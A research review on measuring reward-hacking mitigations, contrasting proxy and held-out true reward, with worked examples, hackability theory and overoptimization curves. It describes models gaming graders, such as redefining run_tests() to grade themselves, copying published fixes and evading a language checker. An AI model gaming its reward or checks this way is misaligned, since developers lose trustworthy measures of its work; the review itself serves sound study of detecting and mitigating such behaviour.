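# Evaluating reward-hacking mitigations with a held-out true objective: separating true reward gains from proxy reward gains

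## Proxy reward, true reward and why both must be measured

In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each of a model's answers a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it particularly for programming and mathematics, because a program can check the results automatically. But the scorer only approximates what the developers want. If the model finds an answer that scores well without doing the task, the algorithm makes that kind of answer more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have tried many remedies, such as penalties for suspicious answers, filters on the training data, better scorers and different prompts. These remedies are hard to evaluate because a model may cheat less only because the remedy has kept it from learning. Researchers usually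 guard against this by also measuring performance on the task in a second way that isn't used in training.

### How training raises a score

Many of the experiments on reward hacking use the same training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then works out an "advantage" for every answer:

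advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to estimate what an answer should score, while GRPO uses the group's average score as that estimate. The objective also penalizes the model for moving far from an earlier copy of itself.

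Suppose a group has sixteen answers, each earning 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. If only one passes, its advantage is nearly 4, and the other fifteen sit slightly below zero. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The advantage doesn't depend on how an answer passed. On a problem that the model cannot yet solve, the only answer that passes may be one that cheats. That answer then gets the advantage of nearly 4, and the update pushes the model strongly towards cheating.

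### A model that can grade itself

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment with exactly this weakness. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems from the programming-puzzle site LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer contains its own definition of `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the real one, and the model's code does the grading. *SimHack* (2026), which uses the same loophole on the same kind of problem, puts the reward in one line:

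reward = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [it passes the real tests OR it passes the loophole check]

An honest solution earns 3.5, and so does a fake test function that does nothing.

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, which here is the whole expression above. The true reward is a measure of what the designers want, or the best available stand-in, and is never used for training. Here it is whether the code passes the original tests. Reward hacking means obtaining proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the intended task. A mitigation is any change to training meant to reduce reward hacking. For instance, Wong and colleagues subtract a penalty when a monitor, which is a classifier or a language-model judge, flags suspected hacking. The proxy-true gap is the mean proxy reward minus the mean true reward on the same answers, with both on the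 same scale. In the coding example, this means dropping the half point for compiling and counting the 3 as a 1.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task that mixes arithmetic and coding, in which the proxy and true rewards are each either 0 or 1. It defines a hack as an answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Hacks are harder to define in most tasks. An answer can overwrite `run_tests()` and also solve the problem, and Wong and colleagues put such answers in a separate category. In a second environment in *SimHack*, the loophole check runs only the examples printed in the prompt, so a program that passes the examples but fails the hidden tests may be cheating or may just have a bug. *SimHack* counts the program as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the other tests. This rule avoids counting ordinary bugs as hacks, but it presumably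 misses some hacks too, because a function that always returns "True" will pass a few hidden tests on any yes-or-no problem.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking for a whole model rather than for single answers. It starts from a reference policy, a baseline way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. A model that cheats on a tenth of its problems but has become much better at the rest has hacked by the per-answer definition but not by Laidlaw's. Most of the coding experiments count hacked answers, but Laidlaw's definition gives a good reason to measure the model before training as well, since that is the obvious reference.

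### What one number hides

Proxy reward can rise while true reward falls, so measuring the proxy alone can be badly misleading. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. It reports GRPO runs in which the share of answers accepted by the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both shares moved in the same direction in all five independent repeats, each with a different random seed. The runs were tiny, with 320 sampled answers each, and started from a model that already cheated a good deal. They show how far the two measures can diverge but give little evidence of how often this happens. Developers do encounter the problem in practice. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but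 instead found the published fix and copied it, which satisfies the tests.

After a mitigation, the proxy reward should usually fall because hacks no longer earn reward, but it also falls if the model has stopped learning. The invented figures below, for 100 answers in each condition, show how much this ambiguity matters. For simplicity, no answer both exploits the grader and solves the problem.

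| Condition | Pass the grader | Pass by exploiting it | Solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Unmitigated run | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Mitigated run, remedy A | 34 | 2 | 32 |
| Mitigated run, remedy B | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Loophole-free baseline | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Both remedies sharply reduce the proxy reward and nearly eliminate the hacks, but B leaves the model worse at programming than it was before training. Only the last column shows this. Without that column, B would if anything look better, with one hack per hundred answers compared with two for the other remedy.

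The hacking rate, the share of answers that get the proxy reward by exploitation, depends on the denominator. Over all answers, A has a rate of 2% and B a rate of 1%. Over only the answers that pass the grader, A has 6% and B has 13%, so the ranking reverses. Khalifa and colleagues use the second denominator when they test their models on other coding benchmarks, because a model that fails every visible test would otherwise seem free of hacking. That seems right for judging how a model gets its reward, though the rate becomes unstable when few answers pass. A rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. For example, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a hacked share that rises from 56.2% to 97.8%, and the arithmetic works only if this is a share of accepted answers. As a share of all answers, it starts at 39%.

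Khalifa and colleagues tested a real counterpart to Remedy B. They tried several mitigations on a model that had learned to hack, including penalties as well as prompts that forbid tampering with the tests. All of the mitigations reduced hacking to below 20%, and the prompts did so faster than the penalties. But the true reward fell to zero under the stricter prompt and settled near 40% under the milder one, while it kept improving with penalties. A researcher who plotted only the hacking rate would have preferred the prompts. Wong and colleagues guard against this mistake by counting a run as a failure if correctness drops below half of the untrained model's rate, even when the model no longer uses the loophole.

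### The four conditions of a full comparison

Wong and colleagues compare every mitigated run with three baselines: the model before training, the model trained with the loophole and no mitigation, and the model trained the same way but with the loophole removed.

Measuring the model before training gives its starting levels of skill and hacking, and the starting level of hacking is not always zero. In another environment, the model plays a doctor and can exploit a loophole that gives partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The untrained model already does this some of the time, so a mitigation that returned hacking to its original rate would have removed all the hacking that training added.

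The unmitigated run shows whether the model learns to hack the reward without the mitigation. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the actual task. Even an ineffective mitigation would have appeared to prevent hacking if tested on one of those six.

The loophole-free baseline shows how much the model could improve without exploiting the loophole, which gives a standard for judging each remedy. In the table, the baseline raises the number of solved problems from 20 to 35, a gain of 15. Remedy A reaches 32, a gain of 12. This comparison needs a task that leaves room for improvement, so Wong and colleagues require that performance can still rise over training once the loophole is gone. However, researchers can build the baseline only for a loophole they already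 know about, and closing it may change more than the scoring. In the medical environment, the loophole depends on a leading question added to the patient's message, so the baseline model trains on somewhat different text.

The mitigated run should differ from the unmitigated one only in the mitigation. Wong and colleagues also run versions in which the monitor has access to the true labels. If a penalty works with a perfect monitor but fails with a realistic one, the problem is with detection rather than the idea of a penalty.

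The trained model can be tested with the loophole open or closed. Wong and colleagues measure performance with it closed, which shows what the model can do when cheating is impossible, while testing with it open shows whether the model cheats when it can. A model might cheat on most problems with the loophole open and still solve a fair number with it closed, so subtracting a true reward measured with the loophole closed from a proxy reward measured with it open does not give the proxy-true gap.

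### Two kinds of pairing

Measuring the gap between proxy reward and true reward requires scoring the *same answers* with both, which is one meaning of "paired design". Researchers can then read, one by one, the answers where the two rewards disagree.

The other meaning concerns two training conditions, say a mitigated and an unmitigated run, tested on the same problems and started from the same seeds. The aim is to cancel noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to an exam: if one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another 60% on last year's, last year's may simply have been easier, whereas the same ten points on one shared paper mean more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. For scores A and B on n shared questions,

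variance of the average difference = (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by the covariance term, which is large when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. If A and B vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems. At around 50% accuracy, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to 2 to 4. If a mitigation reduced true reward by five points, the first two comparisons would not detect it.

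All of that treats the two models as fixed, but training is random too, and pairing by seed is meant to cancel some of that randomness in the same way. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, outcomes under the two policies had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, and an effect on wealth inequality that was clear with pairing could not be distinguished from noise without it. It is uncertain whether language models behave like this. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the seed sets the order of the training data, which two conditions can share. But after a few updates the two models are writing different answers to the same problems, and their runs may have little left in common. Pairing by seed does not reduce the variance of the estimated difference if outcomes are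 uncorrelated, and increases it if they are negatively correlated.

### What "held-out" excludes

A held-out evaluator is a test, model or person whose verdicts don't influence training or the choice of settings or checkpoints (saved copies of the model being trained).

The first exclusion is easy to break by accident. Khalifa and colleagues keep the true reward out of training in their main experiments. But in their penalty experiments, an honest success earns 1 and a hack earns 1 minus a penalty, and their formula uses the true reward to distinguish them, so the true reward is, strictly speaking, no longer held out. This probably does little harm because the true reward is an exact arithmetic check with no errors to exploit, and they point out that a simple comparison of files would catch the tampering just as well. If the true reward came from a fallible judge, using it this way would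 make the judge part of the proxy.

People routinely break the second exclusion. *SPG* (2025), a paper on training another type of language model, reports the best-performing checkpoint of each run and calls this a widely used protocol. As a check, it also split the test set, chose checkpoints on one half and reported results on the other, and its method stayed ahead. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a noisy selection score can itself be overfitted, so the top candidate wins partly by luck. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that reusing the selection questions can overstate the gains, and recommends freezing the choice of checkpoint before an independent evaluation. With reward hacking, if the true reward rises and then collapses as the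 hack takes over, reporting the checkpoint with the highest true reward also hides the collapse. Wong and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of training in advance, at 400 steps in the coding environment.

Testing on held-out problems is different from testing with a held-out evaluator. *PragReST* (2026) chooses its checkpoints on newly generated questions that do not appear in the training data, but scores them with the same judge that supplied the training reward. This would expose a model that had memorized its training questions, but not one that had learned to exploit the judge, because the exploit works on new questions too, just as a fake `run_tests()` works on any LeetCode problem. The weakness affects only checkpoint selection, since *PragReST* takes its final results from separate benchmarks. In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues hold out both the problems and the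 evaluator. They train on 992 problems, test on 238 others, use further problems to build and calibrate the monitors, and measure success with the original tests. Even an evaluator that meets all these conditions may share the proxy's blind spots, because keeping it out of training does not guarantee that its errors differ from the proxy's.

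## What theory says about proxy gains and true gains

When the proxy reward and the true reward are both pass/fail, every answer falls into one of four groups.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy | Honest pass | Hacked pass |
| Fails the proxy | Missed answer | Plain failure |

The top row gives the proxy pass rate and the left-hand column gives the true success rate:

proxy pass rate = honest passes + hacked passes

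true success rate = honest passes + missed answers

Any change in the proxy therefore splits into an honest part and a hacked part:

change in proxy = change in honest passes + change in hacked passes

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses this split, without the missed answers, to work out when training does harm. Let p be the pass rate and q the hacked share of the passes, so that honest passes make up p(1 − q) of all answers. Over a short stretch of training, honest passes fall whenever

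p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p)

The left side is the loss of correct answers as hacks make up a larger share of passes, and the right side is the gain from passing more often. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of passes rises from 20% to 40%. The score rises ten points, but non-hacked passes fall from 40% of answers to 36%.

The label "hacked pass" is slightly unfair, because that cell can also include solutions with ordinary bugs. Khalifa and colleagues show a LeetCode solution that uses a reasonable method and passes the three visible tests, but overlooks one condition and probably fails on other inputs.

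### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They are counts per 100 answers, and for now the proxy accepts every correct answer.

| Condition | Proxy | True | Hacked passes | Change in proxy since before training | Honest part | Hacked part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Unmitigated run | 95 | 15 | 80 | +75 | −5 | +80 |
| Mitigation A | 35 | 33 | 2 | +15 | +13 | +2 |
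| Mitigation B | 6 | 6 | 0 | −14 | −14 | 0 |

Mitigation B has no hacked passes and a proxy-true gap of zero, so it beats A on both measures of hacking. But the model solves fewer problems than it did before training, and fewer than the unmitigated model, which cheats most of the time.

The proxy looks no more informative when we compare each mitigation with the unmitigated run. Under A, the proxy is 60 points lower, the net effect of 78 fewer hacks and 18 more honest passes. Under B, it is 89 points lower, with 80 fewer hacks and 9 fewer honest passes.

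### Correct answers that the proxy rejects

Real checkers also reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers recognized only 86% of correct answers on average across several open mathematics datasets. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most such rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or the reference answer, which rules built to match expressions can't handle.

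Subtracting the true success rate from the proxy pass rate removes the honest passes and leaves

proxy-true gap = hacked passes − missed answers

A gap of zero can therefore mean that the checker makes no errors or that its wrong rejections and wrong passes cancel out. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems and the checker rejects 14% of those correct solutions, which is 7. If the checker also passes 7 hacked solutions, the proxy and the true reward are both 50.

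The gap between proxy and true reward can also change while the amount of hacking stays the same. If the model improves from 20 solved problems to 60 and the checker still rejects 14% of the correct solutions, wrongly rejected solutions rise from 2.8 to 8.4, enough to offset 5.6 points of new hacking in the gap.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on such errors, sets out a simple model of them. Let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes and m the chance that a correct one fails. If neither chance depends on anything except whether the answer is correct, then

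proxy pass rate = f + (1 − f − m) × true success rate

Errors of this kind are fairly harmless. As long as f and m add up to less than 1, a higher proxy means a higher true reward. GRPO also subtracts the group average from every reward, which cancels f, so the errors only weaken the training signal.

Reward hacking violates the assumption behind this formula because training changes which wrong answers the model writes. In the invented example, none of the 80 wrong answers passes before training, so f is 0. After unmitigated training, 80 of the 85 wrong answers pass, so f rises to 94% even though the checker is unchanged. An error rate measured on the untrained model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the error rate later.

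The other rate can change too. In an extreme experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rate fell quickly as the models adapted. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. When missed answers become honest passes in this way, both the proxy and its "honest part" rise, though the model may not be solving any more problems. The honest part of a proxy gain equals the true gain only if the number of missed answers stays the same.

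If the proxy can reject correct answers, the two averages don't determine the number of hacks. Mitigation A, with a proxy reward of 35 and a true reward of 33, could have anywhere from 2 to 35 hacked passes. Mitigation B, with 6 on both, could have anywhere from 0 to 6. The unmitigated run is the only clear case, with 80 to 85 hacked passes. Scoring the same answers with both rewards, and reporting how many fall into each of the four combinations of pass and fail, gives the exact number of hacks.

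### Which answers to divide by

In the worked example, the unmitigated run has a hacking rate of 80% over all answers and 84% over answers that pass the proxy. For mitigation A, the rates are 2% and 5.7%.

Khalifa and colleagues measure hacking as a share of the answers that pass the visible tests, so that a weak model doesn't appear to hack less just because it passes less often. In their view, an answer that fails those tests provides no information about hacking, because it neither solved the task nor exploited the tests.

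This is a good argument when plenty of answers pass, but the rate can be very misleading when few do. Mitigation B has only six passing answers, so one hack among them would make its rate 17%. Finding no hacks among them proves little, because even if 39% of a model's passes were hacks, a sample of six would contain none about one time in twenty. On a problem set too hard for the model to solve without hacking, one hack in a thousand answers gives a rate of 100%. If no answers pass, the rate is undefined.

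The hacked share of passing answers can also fall while hacking spreads. If honest passes rise from 20 to 60 and hacked passes from 10 to 20, that share drops from 33% to 25%, although the model hacks twice as often. For this reason, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* evaluates its remedy by the hacked share of all answers.

Dividing by passing answers also leaves out failed attempts to hack. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found cases in which a model tried to hack and still failed the visible tests. These attempts don't affect the reward, but a developer studying how a model behaves would presumably want to count them.

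*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), by contrast, measures skill only on games in which the agent didn't hack. This is a reasonable way to describe what an agent can do honestly, but it can mislead when used to compare training runs. In the invented example, the unmitigated model gives 20 answers without hacking and 15 are correct, a success rate of 75%. Mitigation A scores 34% and the untrained model 20%. The unmitigated model scores highest because it hacks most of the problems it would otherwise fail, which removes them from the denominator.

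### When a higher proxy guarantees a higher true reward

All of this concerns particular runs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could ever be safe to optimize, whatever path training takes. They work with policies, meaning rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for the same under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

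J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, though it may leave the true reward unchanged.

The main theorem shows that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. The first is a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value and so can't conflict with any other reward. The second is a reward equivalent to the true one, which ranks all policies in the same order and so isn't really a proxy. Roughly, an open set consists of a policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. The set of all policies contains one, as do the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting attention to well-trained or decisive models therefore doesn't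 make any other proxy unhackable.

A policy's value is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for taking that action in that situation times how often the policy does so. Value is therefore a linear function of these frequencies, and a linear function increases fastest in one fixed direction. Unless the proxy value and the true value increase fastest in the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

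One of Skalse and colleagues' examples shows how fragile the exceptions are. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because a policy with a higher proxy reward can at worst tie on true reward. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

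Language models also choose their outputs at random, but their parameters can't produce every possible distribution over answers, so the theorem may not apply to them literally. With pass/fail rewards, though, the theorem is hardly needed to reach its conclusion. If a wrong answer passes the tests, a model that always gives it scores 100% on the proxy and 0% on the true objective. A model that gives a correct answer half the time and a wrong answer that fails the tests the other half scores 50% on both. If training can produce both models, the proxy is hackable.

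This means that someone evaluating a mitigation can't use a proxy score to prove a true gain. Suppose a developer patches a loophole and the model's score on the patched tests goes up. The higher score guarantees a true improvement only if the patched tests never reverse the true order of any two models that training might produce, and one remaining loophole is enough to cause a reversal.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more favorable result for a finite list of policies, such as five finished models that a developer wants to rank. Such a list always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a condition that the original proof had left unstated, which rules out a degenerate case. But the theorem only proves that such a proxy exists. To check whether a particular proxy qualifies, the developer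 would have to measure the true reward of the five models, and would then no longer need the proxy to rank them.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It doesn't account for how large a reversal is or how likely training is to run into it. It also counts reversals in either direction, so a checker with no loopholes is hackable if it rejects one correct answer, because a model that always gave that answer would be perfect but score zero. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't show whether the policy that training produces is good or bad.

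*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a related limit on what training data can reveal. Suppose two worlds have the same checker, but every answer that passes is correct in one, while some are wrong in the other. Training goes identically in both because the checker gives the same verdicts, so even a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients can't be used to tell which world it came from. An alarm based only on that record would go off equally often in both. Nor can any correction based only on the record guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers, since swapping the labels of the hacks and the correct answers would leave the record unchanged.

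This worst-case result allows for every assignment of "correct" and "wrong" that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones. It shows that knowledge of what counts as cheating has to come from somewhere other than the proxy. A monitor that spots a fake `run_tests()` function relies on such outside knowledge, so the result doesn't show that monitors fail. The remedy in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness.

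### Measuring against a reference policy

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable does little to separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead starts from the idea that designers choose proxies that track the goal under ordinary behavior. In its traffic simulation, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated among typical human drivers. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learns to have self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps. This speeds up traffic on the highway, while the cars stuck behind the blockade never reach their destinations.

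Their definition therefore counts a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level as reward hacking only if the proxy is r-correlated. An r-correlated proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions the reference policy produces.

In the invented example, with the untrained model as the reference, the unmitigated run is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and it also forms a reversed pair with the untrained model in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The two definitions classify mitigation B differently. Its proxy and true rewards both fell, so there is no reversal. But its true reward is 6, below the reference's 20, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, read literally, counts it as reward hacking even though it produced no hacked answers. That definition tests whether training left the model worse off. It doesn't measure how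 much learning the hacks displaced, so a loophole-free baseline is still necessary.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains relative to the reference policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. Then

(true gain / σ of true) ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain / σ of proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the reference. To compute it, we divide how often each pair of situation and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the reference, average these ratios over the new policy's behavior, and subtract 1.

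The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Then "proxy minus r times true" has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behavior of size χ² can shift its average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

The invented example shows both the strength and the weakness of the bound. Suppose the untrained model hacks only once in 10,000 answers, and treat all answers of the same kind as a single answer. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.9997, which looks excellent. The unmitigated run makes hacks 8,000 times as common, so χ² is about 6,400 and the bound allows a loss of 5 points, which is the actual loss. For mitigation A, the bound guarantees a gain of almost 13 points, which is also the actual gain.

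But the bound works this well only because the correlation is known exactly. A developer who checked 1,000 of the untrained model's answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no hacks, and would then estimate a perfect correlation. With r = 1, the penalty term is zero, so the formula would wrongly guarantee a true gain of 75 points for a run that lost 5. Even a very high correlation before training is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

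In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise the same concern that the correlation is uncertain in practice. They also point out that the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be for behavior the reference policy never shows. Their method trains against the worst true reward that a given correlation allows. They report that it had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

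### The penalty and its tests

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective:

maximize: proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = (σ of proxy) × √(1 − r²)

The penalty for departing from the reference policy gets stronger as the correlation gets weaker. Ordinary language model training often includes a similar penalty based on the KL divergence instead of χ². The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so an answer that becomes 8,000 times as common contributes about 9 to the average that makes up the KL divergence, compared with about 8,000 to the average for χ².

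They compare how often each policy reaches a situation as well as what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions alone gives the same result for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the difference matters mainly for agents that take many steps.

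Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments with a separate measure of true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, and higher numbers are better. In the chatbot environment, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
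| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and adding the penalty did better. The penalty captured about 85% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic policy. This fits the theory, which protects against falling below the reference policy but does not guarantee much improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the lower bound on true-reward improvement never rises above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards.

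The true reward in these tests is not fully held out. The table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which appears to mean the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose it that way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also plot the results across a range of strengths, and the χ² penalty works well over a fairly wide part of it. The chatbot row has no entry for training on the true reward because, with enough optimization, a model could hack the larger reward model too.

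## Simulations in which a second reward model stands in for human judgement

No program can reliably check whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful. For tasks like these, developers usually train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score for each answer. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula:

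probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is what people would think of the answers. Measuring the true reward throughout many training runs would take a huge number of human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a second, larger reward model. Many later tests of mitigations have copied this design.

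### From gold labels to two curves

A larger model, called the gold reward model, stands in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. The starting policy, a smaller model from the GPT-3 series, wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized the policy against a proxy and scored its answers with both reward models. They used the gold model's labels in place of human labels to train the proxy, but never optimized the policy directly against the gold model's scores.

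They optimized the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and separately with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and a larger n optimizes the proxy score more strongly.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a very small proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

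To measure how far optimization has moved the policy, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A policy that dropped half of its original output and produced everything else twice as often would have a KL of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9 nats.

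Plotted against this distance, both scores rise at first. Later the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called overoptimization.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold scores well. Both are functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. In each, the constant α governs the early gains, and the constant β governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. The gold score is measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

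| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

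Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at one standard deviation above the start, when d = 2. This is a KL of 4 nats, or choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75 standard deviations above the start. The proxy score would still be rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would generate 150 times as many answers and select a worse one.

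The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula still fitted, which is good evidence for it. The reinforcement learning formula must fail very near the start because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline on their own. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from the policy producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores are less reliable. This would explain why β was smaller for larger proxies,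 which are presumably more robust. They tried only two policy sizes, and the larger one made little difference to overoptimization. The gold score rose less for the 6-billion-parameter policy than for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

### How much optimization the data can support

In the 2022 experiments, training the proxies on more comparisons led to better gold scores, but the results didn't yield a clean rule for the size of the improvement. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

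Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule that includes the amount of data. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use and M is the number of comparisons, then

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

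The derivation treats the gold scores of all possible answers as independent draws from one normal distribution. A policy that knows nothing about the scores gains nothing on average. Moving it by K nats can raise its average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K). The data sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The "1 +" in the formula covers the case where no relevant answer appears in the data.

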